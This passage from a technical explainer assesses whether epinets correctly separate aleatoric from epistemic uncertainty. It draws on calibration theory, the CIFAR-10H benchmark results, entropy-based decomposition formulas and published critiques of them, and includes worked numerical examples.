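Two research groups have compared epinets' estimates with answers from at least 50 people per picture. In one test, the epinet reported only about a fifth of its actual squared error as epistemic uncertainty. In the other, the epinet estimated the noise about as accurately as an eight-member ensemble, but both estimates were far off. Both groups used mostly default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

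### What one label per input cannot show

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts from X-ray scans whether a bone needs a cast. The model predicts a 50% chance for each scan in a large group. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may be clear positives and half clear negatives, which the model can't tell apart.

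As with the rabbit and duck drawings, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. Collecting more scans with one label each doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because the labels split 50–50 in both, however many there are. A second label from an independent doctor distinguishes them, because the two doctors give all four pairs of answers equally often if the scans are ambiguous but always agree if the scans are clear.

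The pairs here are frequencies that we can count over a group of scans and compare with a prediction, whereas the pairs for the drawings described a network's prediction for a single input.

### Second-order and higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs that receive the same predicted spread, the true label probabilities vary exactly as predicted. For an epinet, the predicted spread is the spread of its predictions across z.

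Suppose that for each of 1,000 drawings, half of an epinet's versions give "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The epinet is higher-order calibrated for this group if 90% of people would call each of 500 drawings a rabbit and 10% would call each of the other 500 a rabbit. The spread of the versions' probabilities for one drawing has to match the spread, across all drawings that get the same prediction, in the share of people who would say "rabbit".

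Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, define a weaker condition, second-order calibration. The model must correctly predict the mean, variances and covariances of the true probabilities in the group. They prove this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. In the example, 41% of the drawings should get two "rabbit" labels, 41% two "duck" labels and 18% one of each.

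Two labels per drawing can't confirm the whole spread, though. Suppose that everyone calls 32% of the drawings rabbits, everyone calls another 32% ducks, and people split evenly on the remaining 36%. The pairs come out exactly as the epinet predicted, but the average entropy doesn't:

| | Predicted spread | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Two labels match | 82% | 82% |
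| Three labels match | 73% | 73% |
| Four labels match | 66% | 69% |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.250 |

This epinet is second-order calibrated, yet it overstates the aleatoric entropy by 30%. Only a fourth label per drawing would reveal the error.

For two classes, this problem disappears if one measures noise by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy, where p is the probability of one class. Its average is twice the share of pairs that disagree, or 0.36 for both spreads. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough for this measure, while entropy may need many more. They also prove that the distance between a predictor calibrated on k labels and full higher-order calibration is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k. For two classes and 100 labels, that is 0.1 on a scale that runs to 2.

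### What the theorem guarantees

If a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the true noise averaged over all inputs that receive the same prediction. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of those inputs' true label distributions from their mean. Ahdritz and colleagues prove this without any assumption about the process that generates the data, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantee holds only if the model can represent that process.

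The guarantee covers only averages over groups of inputs. A group with an estimated noise of 0.3 nats may contain some drawings with none and others with 0.6. A good predictor must also distinguish between inputs. A network that ignores its input and predicts the overall mix of label distributions for every drawing is perfectly higher-order calibrated, but it can't help anyone find the ambiguous drawings. Calibration on one population of inputs also doesn't carry over to a different one.

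Training an epinet doesn't ensure that it meets the theorem's condition. Johnson and colleagues point out that the theoretical argument for training it on single labels assumes that the process that generates the data has a particular form.

Good joint log loss doesn't show that the split is calibrated either. It depends partly on how well an epinet links the labels of different inputs, whereas second-order calibration concerns the size of the uncertainty about each input. An epinet could link related drawings correctly and still understate its ignorance about all of them.

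### A test of the epistemic part

Johnson and colleagues tested epinets on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by at least 50 people. They trained every method on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, fine-tuned it on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested it on the other half.

For each photograph and class, they compared the variance of the predicted probability with the squared difference between the average prediction and the share of people who chose that class. In a second-order calibrated predictor, the two agree on average. To score a method, the researchers sorted all the predictions by variance, divided them into 100 equal bins and averaged the gap between the two quantities. They report totals over the ten classes:

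| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Pair predictor | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair predictor with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

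An evidential network directly outputs a distribution over label probabilities. The pair predictors are Johnson and colleagues' own method. They have 100 outputs, one for each pair of classes, and train on two people's labels for the same photograph. The paper's title refers to a student who copies, because seeing one person's answer improves the prediction of another person's only if the network hasn't already learned how people answer.

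The epinet's average squared error was 4.7 times its average predicted variance. Its calibration error, 0.056, equals the difference between the two averages, so the epinet must have understated its epistemic uncertainty in nearly every bin. Reporting no epistemic uncertainty at all would have given a calibration error of 0.071, which is not much worse.

The ensemble and SNGP also underestimated their ignorance, so the problem isn't unique to epinets. The epinet's ordinary calibration error was 0.02, about the same as the single network's, so checking only ordinary calibration would not have revealed the problem.

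### Adding noise and adding ignorance

Johnson and colleagues also changed the task in two ways. One change added pure noise. They split each class into three, such as dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3, and assigned the new labels at random with fixed probabilities. The photographs stayed the same, so there was nothing new to learn from them. The other change scrambled the pixels in the middle of every photograph in the same way. This loses no information, because the scrambling is reversible, but it makes the photographs much harder for the network to learn. The epinet responded as follows:

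| Task | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.2 |
| Added noise | 0.083 | 0.041 | 2.0 |
| Scrambled pixels | 0.044 | 0.314 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.5 |

The added noise should have lowered the epinet's epistemic variance, because the squares of an error on "dog" add up to less when the error is spread over three smaller classes. The epinet's actual squared error did fall, from 0.071 to 0.041, but its predicted variance rose more than fivefold. The ensemble's predicted variance correctly fell, from 0.014 to 0.007, as its squared error fell from 0.053 to 0.027.

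This result is the most direct evidence that an epinet can misclassify noise as ignorance, but it comes from a single training run. The result for scrambled pixels alone also comes from one run, while the original and combined tasks had eight runs each.

The softmax function may explain this rise. Suppose the versions' logits vary by 0.5 on either side of their average. The versions' probabilities then range only from 0.984 to 0.994 if the average logit corresponds to a probability of 0.99, but from 0.38 to 0.62 if it corresponds to 0.5. Noisy labels keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so leftover variation from the prior network has a larger effect on them. SNGP, which also derives its uncertainty from random variation in the logits, had a similar rise, from 0.005 to 0.030.

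Scrambling the pixels tripled the epinet's predicted variance but more than quadrupled its squared error, so the estimate rose far too little. On the combined task, the epinet had the lowest second-order calibration error among methods that didn't train on pairs, at 0.089, compared with 0.112 for SNGP and 0.134 for the ensemble. That may be partly luck, because added noise inflated its estimate while scrambling left it too small, and the two errors could offset each other.

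### Were the epinets tuned as well as their rivals?

Johnson and colleagues ran the same search over learning rate and weight decay for each method except the ensemble, which reused the single network's settings. The search had 250 trials before fine-tuning and 500 during it. They copied the epinet's own settings, including a prior scale of 4 and a 20-dimensional index, from DeepMind's code library. They also used defaults for SNGP's special settings, but leaving the prior scale untuned may have particularly handicapped the epinet. This epinet also had no convolutional prior.

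The search chose the settings with the best marginal predictions, which tends to favour versions that agree. The researchers didn't tune for second-order calibration, because most developers have no repeated labels to measure it with.

A larger prior could probably have corrected the average on the original task. The spread of the probabilities would have had to roughly double, since variance grows with the square of the spread. But the same change would have made the epinet's overstatement on the noisy task much worse, so no single rescaling fits all the tasks.

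All the methods had the same labels, but only the pair predictors' loss used the fact that two labels belonged to the same photograph. The other methods treated the labels as separate examples. The pair predictors' lower scores therefore show the value of training on pairs, but not that these predictors are better than epinets when each input has only one label.

### A test of the aleatoric part

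Ahdritz and colleagues used the same photographs but measured the error in the estimated noise. They grouped the photographs by predicted class and confidence, then compared each method's aleatoric entropy with the average entropy of the human labels within each group.

They attached an epinet to a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, trained the two together for about 20 more passes through the data, and used 50 draws of z per photograph at test time. Their own method also starts from a trained network, but uses 5,000 photographs that were each labeled by more than one person. For each group of photographs, it replaces the network's prediction with the collection of label shares in that group. If two people label a photograph, for example, each class has a share of 0, ½ or 1.

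| Method | Repeated labels per calibration photograph | Error in aleatoric entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all uncertainty counted as noise | None | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble of eight | None | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | None | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Grouped label shares | 2 | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| Grouped label shares | 5 | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| Grouped label shares | 10 | 0.088 | 91.2% |
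| Grouped label shares | 50 | 0.026 | 91.2% |

The epinet's error was 39% lower than the single network's, so its split contained some information about noise. It matched the ensemble, with a small loss of accuracy. The score of 0.026 isn't a fair target for either, because it required 50 labels for each calibration photograph.

The two-label method underestimates entropy, so the comparison doesn't show that the epinet was as informative as two labels per photograph. If people are evenly split on a photograph, two labels agree half the time, and the recorded shares then have zero entropy. The average recorded entropy is therefore only 0.347 nats, half the true value of 0.693. A better method using the same pairs of labels could have had a smaller error.

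The size of the errors is also hard to interpret. Ahdritz and colleagues report that the human labels have an average entropy of 0.17. If every photograph counted equally, a method that always estimated zero noise would have an average error of 0.17, lower than the epinet's. The comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the error values themselves.

As in the other study, the epinet had default settings. The researchers also normalised each index after drawing it. If that means rescaling it to length 1, it would have shrunk a typical 20-dimensional index by a factor of about 4.5, and so reduced the prior network's contribution. They don't report a search over prior scales, which could have compensated for this. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the photographs, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

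### Ordinary calibration and coverage

Other comparisons measure only the total uncertainty. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, included epinets in a test on CIFAR-100, using an image transformer that had already trained on ImageNet. Their own method freezes the network and gives each ensemble member a small set of trainable corrections to its weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

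| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 |
| Ensemble of 16 | 79.8% | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 |
| LoRA-Ensemble of 16 | 82.5% | 0.035 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 |

The epinet nearly matched the full ensemble's accuracy but was less well calibrated. However, Mühlematter and colleagues tested something closer to an ensemble of epinets on a shared base than to the original design. They trained 16 separate epinets instead of one, each with its own prior network, and averaged their predictions, while continuing to train the large base network.

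The last row shows that a method can be well calibrated in the ordinary sense without a useful split. The best-calibrated method was a single network with LoRA, which has only one version, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero for every picture, however unfamiliar.

*E-PINNs* tests epinets on physics equations and reports their coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. Their coverage was similar to that of Bayesian networks sampled with a slow but thorough method, and their intervals were often about as narrow. The epinets also took less computation and were better calibrated than dropout.

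This is encouraging evidence about an epinet's total uncertainty, which the paper divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts with the usual variance formula. Coverage of the total can't confirm that division, because an interval can have the right width even if the method has confused ignorance with noise. For example, if the epistemic standard deviation is 3 and the aleatoric one is 4, the total is 5, and it is still 5 if the method swaps them.

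### Checking an epinet with repeated labels

A developer who has two labels for each input in a sample can measure second-order calibration directly. The sample should be drawn at random from the kind of inputs the epinet will face, and should not include its training data. If the developer collects second labels only for disputed cases, the sample will contain too much noise. The two labels also have to be independent. Labels from two people who confer, or from one person who remembers an earlier answer, will agree too often and make noise look like ignorance.

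For one class, such as "rabbit", the check has four steps:

1. Run the epinet with many draws of z, and record the average probability m and the variance v for each input.
2. Code each label as 1 if it is "rabbit" and 0 otherwise, giving y₁ and y₂.
3. Compute (y₁ − m) × (y₂ − m) for each input.
4. Sort the inputs by v, divide them into bins, and compare the average product with the average v in each bin.

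Because the labels are independent once the input is fixed, the product's expected value is the squared error, (p − m)², where p is the true probability of "rabbit". Label noise cancels out on average, although the product for a single input may be negative. In a calibrated epinet, the two averages in each bin should agree.

Suppose a bin holds 1,000 drawings with m = 0.5 and v = 0.04, because half of the versions predict 0.7 and half predict 0.3. The product is 0.25 when two labels match and −0.25 when they differ. If 820 pairs match, the average product is 0.16, four times the reported variance. The standard error is about 0.006, or about 0.02 with 100 drawings, so a few hundred pairs per bin can reveal a large error. The developer should check ordinary calibration before attributing the gap to the disagreement between versions, because a wrong average prediction also raises the average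 product.

Johnson and colleagues turn the same products into a correction for two-class problems. They divide each product by the reported variance (or by a small minimum, if the variance is tiny) and compute an upper confidence limit γ for the average ratio. For a randomly chosen input, the chance that the prediction is off by at least

√(γ × v / β)

is then at most β, where v is again subject to the minimum. If γ × v is 0.001, an error of 0.14 or more has at most a 5% chance. If it is 0.16, the formula gives 1.79, which says nothing about a probability. The correction is valid for any data, but one multiplier can't repair an epinet that understates its ignorance for some inputs and overstates it for others.

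With more pairs, a developer could correct each bin separately or use the grouping method of Ahdritz and colleagues. That method replaces the predicted spread and uses the network only to decide which inputs belong together. With ten classes and two labels per input, its formal guarantee requires about 8,200 inputs in each group to get within 0.1 of the correct distribution of label pairs with 95% confidence.

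### When every input has one label

Some outcomes happen only once. For example, we can't repeat a patient's illness to get a second label for whether they recover. Single labels can still expose some errors.

*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether any weighted average of an ensemble's predictions is calibrated. A second network learns the weights, which can vary by input. The test compares the calibration error of the best average with the errors that would arise by chance if that average were correct. A developer could apply it to an epinet by fixing a few dozen values of z and treating the resulting versions of the network as the ensemble.

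Failing the test is evidence that the true probabilities lie outside the range of the versions' predictions, but passing doesn't show that the range is right. Predictions that range from 0 to 1 would include the true probability for any input. And if every version gives 50% for all the X-ray scans in the group, the test passes whether the scans are ambiguous or clear.

A second model can sometimes show that an epinet has understated its ignorance. Suppose the epinet gives 1,000 scans a 50% probability and reports an epistemic variance of 0.04. The second model divides the scans into two equal groups, and in fresh data with one label per scan, 90% of the labels are positive in one group and 10% in the other. The true probabilities must then have a variance of at least 0.16, so the epinet's figure is too low. If the second model finds no such division, the scans may be ambiguous, or both models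 may have missed the same pattern. Johnson and colleagues note that this kind of error has a usable lower bound but is hard to bound from above.

A developer who can retrain the epinet can also use the added-noise experiment, which needs only one label per input. It involves randomly splitting each class into several subclasses, retraining the epinet and comparing the total epistemic variance before and after. The new labels add only a few fixed probabilities to learn, so with enough data the variance should not rise. If it does, the epinet's epistemic variance includes noise in the data.

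## How are the two uncertainties read off an epinet, and do the formulas measure them?

For a classifier, both kinds of uncertainty come from formulas applied to the epinet's predictions at many values of z. The formulas assume that these predictions are equally plausible, so the estimates are wrong if their spread across z is wrong. Critics argue that the formulas can mislead even when the spread is right.

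### From draws of z to two numbers

The calculation for one input has five steps:

1. Run the base network once and keep its logits and features.
2. Draw N values of z and compute the class probabilities for each.
3. Average the N sets of probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
4. Take the entropy of each set separately and average the N results. This is the aleatoric part.
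5. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The difference is the mutual information, or epistemic part.

Suppose a drawing could be a rabbit, a duck or a hare, and four draws of z give these predictions:

| Draw | Rabbit | Duck | Hare | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.802 |
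| Average prediction | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.081 |

The four entropies average 0.826, so the epistemic part is 1.081 − 0.826 = 0.255 nats.

Four draws are too few for a reliable estimate. With a single draw, the average prediction is that draw, so the epistemic part is always zero. Suppose the epinet gives each of the four predictions above for a quarter of all index values, which makes 0.255 the exact answer. A program that draws z at random would get these results on average:

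| Draws of z | Average epistemic estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.227 |
| 100 | 0.252 |

The estimate of the epistemic part comes out too low because the average of a small sample lies closer to the sample's members than the true average does, which lowers the total entropy. The aleatoric part has no such bias. With the 50 draws that Ahdritz and colleagues used, the epistemic estimate in this example would be about 2% too low.

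Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, reduce the bias with a jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each draw left out in turn. The corrected value is

N × (estimate from all N draws) − (N − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out estimates).

With two draws, the leave-one-out estimates are zero, so the correction doubles the average estimate from 0.117 to 0.235. The correction needs no further runs of the network, but it can overshoot. For the four draws in the first table, it gives a total of 1.184 nats, although the entropy of three classes cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.099. Taking more draws works better for an epinet, since each one requires little computation.

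### Numerical outcomes need a separate noise estimate

A plain epinet for numerical outcomes outputs a single number for each z, such as one predicted rating, rather than a distribution. The spread across z represents ignorance, and nothing in the output represents noise. The earlier rating example avoided this problem by assuming a known noise variance.

Guilhoto and colleagues add noise through a second random input, ε, which is independent of z. In their two-index framework, the outcome is

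Y = g(x, z, ε).

The epistemic index z selects a hypothesis, and the aleatoric index ε produces random outcomes under that hypothesis. The framework also covers Bayesian networks and ensembles of generative models. For an epinet, it becomes

Y = μ(x) + η(x, z) + σ(x) × ε,

where μ is the base network, η is the epinet and ε is a standard Gaussian number. The new part is σ(x), the output of a network that estimates the standard deviation of the noise and does not take z as an input.

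Suppose four draws of z give average ratings of 4, 5, 7 and 8, and σ is 1. The epistemic variance is 2.5, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the total is 3.5. If η is linear in z, the mutual information also has a simple form:

½ × ln(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the variance across z. With v = 2.5 it is 0.63 nats for σ = 1 but only 0.24 for σ = 2. The versions disagree just as much in both cases, but a noisier rating reveals less about which version is right.

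The noise estimate σ² can include some of the ignorance. Epinet training normally averages the loss over z. With a Gaussian log loss, the best σ² at an input with many labels is then the average squared error over both the labels and z. When the average prediction is exactly right, this equals the true noise variance plus v, the variance of the predictions across z. If the noise variance is 1 and v is 0.25, σ² becomes 1.25 and the reported total becomes 1.5, which counts v twice. Fitting σ² to the errors of the average prediction would avoid the double counting.

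### When does the epistemic part vanish?

Guilhoto and colleagues prove that mutual information falls to zero as the training data grow, under four conditions:

- Some setting of the weights makes almost every version match the true distribution of outcomes.
- Training converges to that setting.
- Near that setting, a small change in the weights has only a small effect on the predictions, with one limit that holds for all values of z.
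- No version gives an outcome more than a fixed multiple of the probability that the average prediction gives it.

The proof starts from the ideal weights, where the versions agree and the mutual information is zero. The last two conditions ensure that mutual information changes smoothly near those weights, so it approaches zero as the weights approach the ideal. With one further condition on how entropy varies, the aleatoric part also converges to the true entropy.

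The conclusion depends largely on the second condition, which assumes that the versions agree by the end of training. An epinet trained with a fixed weight-decay penalty for every example may not satisfy it, because such training never quite cancels the prior and so leaves some mutual information.

A Gaussian index also breaks the third condition and, for numerical outcomes, the fourth. If the output is linear in z, even a tiny coefficient moves the prediction a long way for extreme values of z, so no single bound on this movement holds for every z. The conclusion can still hold without these conditions, since mutual information in the formula above still goes to zero as v does. But the theorem itself does not cover the regression epinet that the same paper describes.

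### Versions that agree in mean and variance

The main argument for mutual information over variance in regression is that variance can miss disagreement between predictions with several peaks. Suppose one version of a model predicts that half of all people will rate a drawing 2 and half will rate it 8. Another predicts that 64% will rate it 5, 18% will rate it 0 and 18% will rate it 10. Both predictions have a variance of 9 and a mean of 5, and because the means are equal, the epistemic variance is zero. But the predictions have no rating in common, so a single rating would show which version is right. If the two versions are equally plausible, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

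Guilhoto and colleagues use a geometric example to show that different distributions can have the same variance. Points spread evenly around a circle have the same mean and variance as points gathered in two small patches on opposite sides, but their entropies differ. In the equivalent example on spheres, the entropy gap grows without limit as the number of dimensions increases.

The researchers then used a lower bound on mutual information to choose which inputs to label, because the exact value has no simple formula for continuous outcomes. They tested it on three synthetic problems, starting from 100 labels and ending with 1,100 on the first two and 550 on the third. The table gives the final log loss on test data, averaged over five runs. Lower is better, and the scales differ between columns:

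| How the method chose inputs | Mixture of three Gaussians | Particles that hop between two wells | Competing material phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 39.7 | 518 | 2.21 |
| Largest epistemic variance | 32.6 | 122 | 2.06 |
| BAIT (most informative about last-layer weights) | 32.3 | 281 | 2.19 |
| Core-Set (even coverage of the features) | 30.6 | 304 | 1.99 |
| Mutual information bound | 31.1 | 71 | 1.99 |

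The bound clearly performed best on the particle problem, where two versions can predict the same average position for a particle but different wells it might occupy. On the other two problems, it performed about as well as Core-Set. On the first, choosing by variance with some added randomness did equally well, with a loss of 31.0.

These results come from ensembles of eight mixture density networks, each of which outputs a weighted sum of several Gaussians. The researchers did not test an epinet. The regression epinet above could not have benefited in the same way, since all its versions are single Gaussians with the same variance and can differ only in their means. To benefit, it would need a more flexible noise model whose shape depends on z.

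### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) checked whether the entropy formula has the properties they think any measure of uncertainty should have. Their proofs are about the formula itself, so they apply to an epinet even if its spread across z is exactly right.

One such property is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. For a learner who considers every share of "rabbit" voters, from 0 to 1, equally likely, the formula assigns 0.193 nats to ignorance and 0.5 to noise. A second learner knows more: that everybody agrees about the drawing, but not which animal they see. Yet the formula gives this learner the maximum epistemic uncertainty, 0.693 nats.

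Mutual information also depends on where the predictions lie. If the share of "rabbit" voters is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.027 nats. Shifting that range to between 0 and 0.4 raises it to 0.047 nats, even though the width is the same. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a shift like this should not change the epistemic part.

They are also wrong that mutual information can fail to rise when the versions spread out around the same mean. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the average entropy. The total entropy depends only on the mean, and the average entropy falls as the versions move apart, so mutual information must rise. Their counterexample compares two beliefs with different means (0.7 and 0.5).

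The aleatoric estimate is also flawed, because it changes as data accumulate even though the true noise does not. When the learner knows nothing, the true noise could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693 nats, and the formula's 0.5 is only an average over the possibilities. When Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of two image collections, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases. They conclude that subtracting ignorance from the total gives, at best, a lower bound on the noise.

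Those experiments tested the formula together with the method that produced the predictions. They used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around one trained network's weights. For shapes from an unfamiliar class, almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation, while both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose with the ensemble. A few other tests used random forests and small networks, but none used an epinet.

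Whether the first objection matters depends on what mutual information is used for. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the mathematics is correct and describe mutual information as a measure of conflict between hypotheses, which fits its role in joint predictions. After one "rabbit" label, the learner who knows nothing raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.67, while the one who knows that everybody agrees raises it to 1. Mutual information is higher for the second learner because the labels depend more on each other. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks but keeps the measure because of its conceptual basis and practical success.

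### Estimates that rise and fall together

If the formulas separated two kinds of uncertainty, inputs with high noise estimates would often have low ignorance estimates, and vice versa. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that this rarely happened. They measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when both put the inputs in the same order. For the twelve methods that supply a spread of predictions, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

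Mucsányi and colleagues blame the formulas. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rare in ImageNet and the network's epistemic uncertainty about them is therefore higher. To estimate how much, they compared the models' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human labels and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's entropy and a separate measure of how far a photograph lies from the training data.

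The figure of 0.45 may understate the unavoidable part of the correlation, since many photographs have tied human entropies, which limits how high the correlation can go. The method that supplies the predictions may also contribute, because the same disagreement in logits has less effect on confident predictions, as in the added-noise test. If two versions' rabbit-minus-duck logit gaps differ by 1, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are 0.663 and 0.030 nats around a probability of 0.5, but 0.060 and 0.0012 nats around 0.99. An epinet whose versions disagreed by about the same amount in logits on every drawing would therefore have a rank correlation near 1, while one whose versions disagreed mainly about unfamiliar drawings could have a much lower correlation.

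The benchmark did not include an epinet. The closest method was a shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared network. It had the lowest correlation on ImageNet, which is mildly encouraging for designs that share a base. But this result may not carry over to epinets, because the shallow ensemble has no prior network and trains on the log loss of the average prediction, while an epinet averages the log losses of its versions. The shallow ensemble also did no better than an ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues used the formula's own two estimates, rather than the best alternative estimates, for their intended tasks.

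### Limits that come from counting versions

Christensen and colleagues study the entropy formula when it is computed from only N predictions. The epistemic part can never exceed the logarithm of N or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. On ImageNet, the limit is 2.30 nats with ten ensemble members and 6.91 nats with 1,000 draws of z.

When the average prediction is confident, having few versions also limits how much of the uncertainty the formula can count as epistemic. Suppose the average probability of "duck" is 0.01 and the only alternative is "rabbit", so the total uncertainty is 0.056 nats. With ten versions, the aleatoric part is smallest if one version gives "duck" a probability of 0.1 and the rest give it 0. Even then, the formula counts 0.033 nats as noise and 0.023 as ignorance. With 1,000 versions, ten could be certain of "duck" and the others certain of "rabbit", and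 all 0.056 nats would be epistemic.

Using a finite number of versions, N, rules out some otherwise possible combinations of the two uncertainties, but only where the aleatoric part is at most ln 2 / N, which is 0.069 nats for ten versions and 0.0007 for 1,000. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact shape of this region for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two.

They suggest that this limit helps explain why the epistemic share of total uncertainty often shrinks in larger networks, which make more confident predictions. They trained ensembles and dropout networks with 4 million to 41 million weights on two image collections, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% as the networks grew. Adding ensemble members raised the share but did not clearly make the two estimates less entangled.

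This objection applies when the formula is used on a small set of predictions, whatever their source. The researchers did not test epinets, which can largely avoid the limit with 1,000 draws. But more draws only give a more accurate estimate of the epinet's existing spread. If training has made its versions too similar, the epistemic part will still be too small.

### Other ways to measure the split

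One reply is to replace entropy with variance and to treat each class separately. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed measures of this kind. They apply the variance formula described earlier to one class at a time, with that class coded as 1 and the others as 0. The four draws at the start of the section give:

| Class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
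| Rabbit | 0.2400 | 0.1750 | 0.0650 |
| Duck | 0.2275 | 0.1850 | 0.0425 |
| Hare | 0.1875 | 0.1200 | 0.0675 |

This shows where the versions' predictions differ, which a single number can't show. The predictions vary about as much for "hare" as for "rabbit", although "hare" is the top prediction in only one draw. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount leaves the epistemic part unchanged.

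Label-wise variance has the same problem with complete ignorance as mutual information. The epistemic variance is 0.083 for the learner who knows nothing about a drawing and 0.25 for the learner who knows that everybody agrees. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) therefore overstate the case in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* when they write that label-wise variance avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found.

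*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead divides mutual information itself among the classes, using an approximation to the entropy. Each class's share is about the variance of its probability divided by twice its average probability. In the example, "hare" contributes 0.135 nats, "rabbit" 0.081 and "duck" 0.061. These sum to 0.277, while the exact mutual information is 0.255. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to disagreement about rare classes, which may suit a system that has to catch rare but serious cases.

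Another option is to average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of versions. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) point out that the computation grows with the square of the number of versions. With 1,000 draws of z, it covers 999,000 ordered pairs. They propose a score that takes less computation and compares the gap between the two most likely classes with the spread of the predictions. In the example, the gap between "rabbit" and "duck" is only 0.05, while the standard deviations of their probabilities across draws are 0.25 and 0.21, so the top choice is not secure. The score helps to decide whether to trust an answer, but does not measure how much of the uncertainty is noise.

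Alamri and colleagues give a more radical reply, starting from the decision and deriving the measures from its loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the model's best report, calculated from the model's own predictions. The epistemic part is how much that loss would fall, on average, if we knew which version of the model was right.

The same subtraction works for practical costs. Suppose sending a drawing to an expert costs 1, while failing to send a hare costs 5. With the average probability of 0.25 for "hare", not sending the drawing has an expected cost of 1.25, so it is better to send it, at a cost of 1. If we knew which version was right, we would keep the drawing under each of the first three, at an expected cost of 0.5, and send it under the fourth, at a cost of 1. The average cost would then be 0.625, so ignorance adds 0.375 to the expected cost. The disagreement between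 rabbit and duck adds nothing, because it doesn't affect whether to send the drawing.

Such a measure has to change with the decision, so a developer cannot compute one epistemic score and reuse it for every decision. It also relies on the same predictions as the older formulas. Alamri and colleagues include a separate term for the gap between the model and reality, but nobody can compute that term from the predictions alone. If an epinet's versions all make the same mistake, every measure of epistemic uncertainty described here will be zero or close to it.

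## Does the split match what more data could and could not teach?

The split does not always match what more data could teach a network. Measuring something new can remove noise (aleatoric uncertainty), and some ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) remains however much of the same data the network receives. Developers often take the split as advice to collect more data where the epistemic part is large and to stop where the aleatoric part is. That advice rests on a common reading, stated by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is not.

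### A label that depends on two inputs

Suppose people read one of two equally common captions before they label an ambiguous drawing. Everyone who reads "at Easter" says "rabbit", and everyone who reads "on the pond" says "duck". The drawing and the caption together determine the label, but the network receives only the drawing.

With enough labels, every version of the predictor gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5, so the entropy formula reports 0.693 nats of noise and no ignorance. Another million labels would change nothing. Even repeated labels would support the result, because two people with randomly chosen captions agree half the time. Yet recording the caption would remove all of the uncertainty:

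| Inputs | Labels seen with these inputs | Aleatoric part (nats) | Epistemic part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Many | 0.693 | 0 |
| Drawing and caption | None | 0 | 0.693 |
| Drawing and caption | Many | 0 | 0 |

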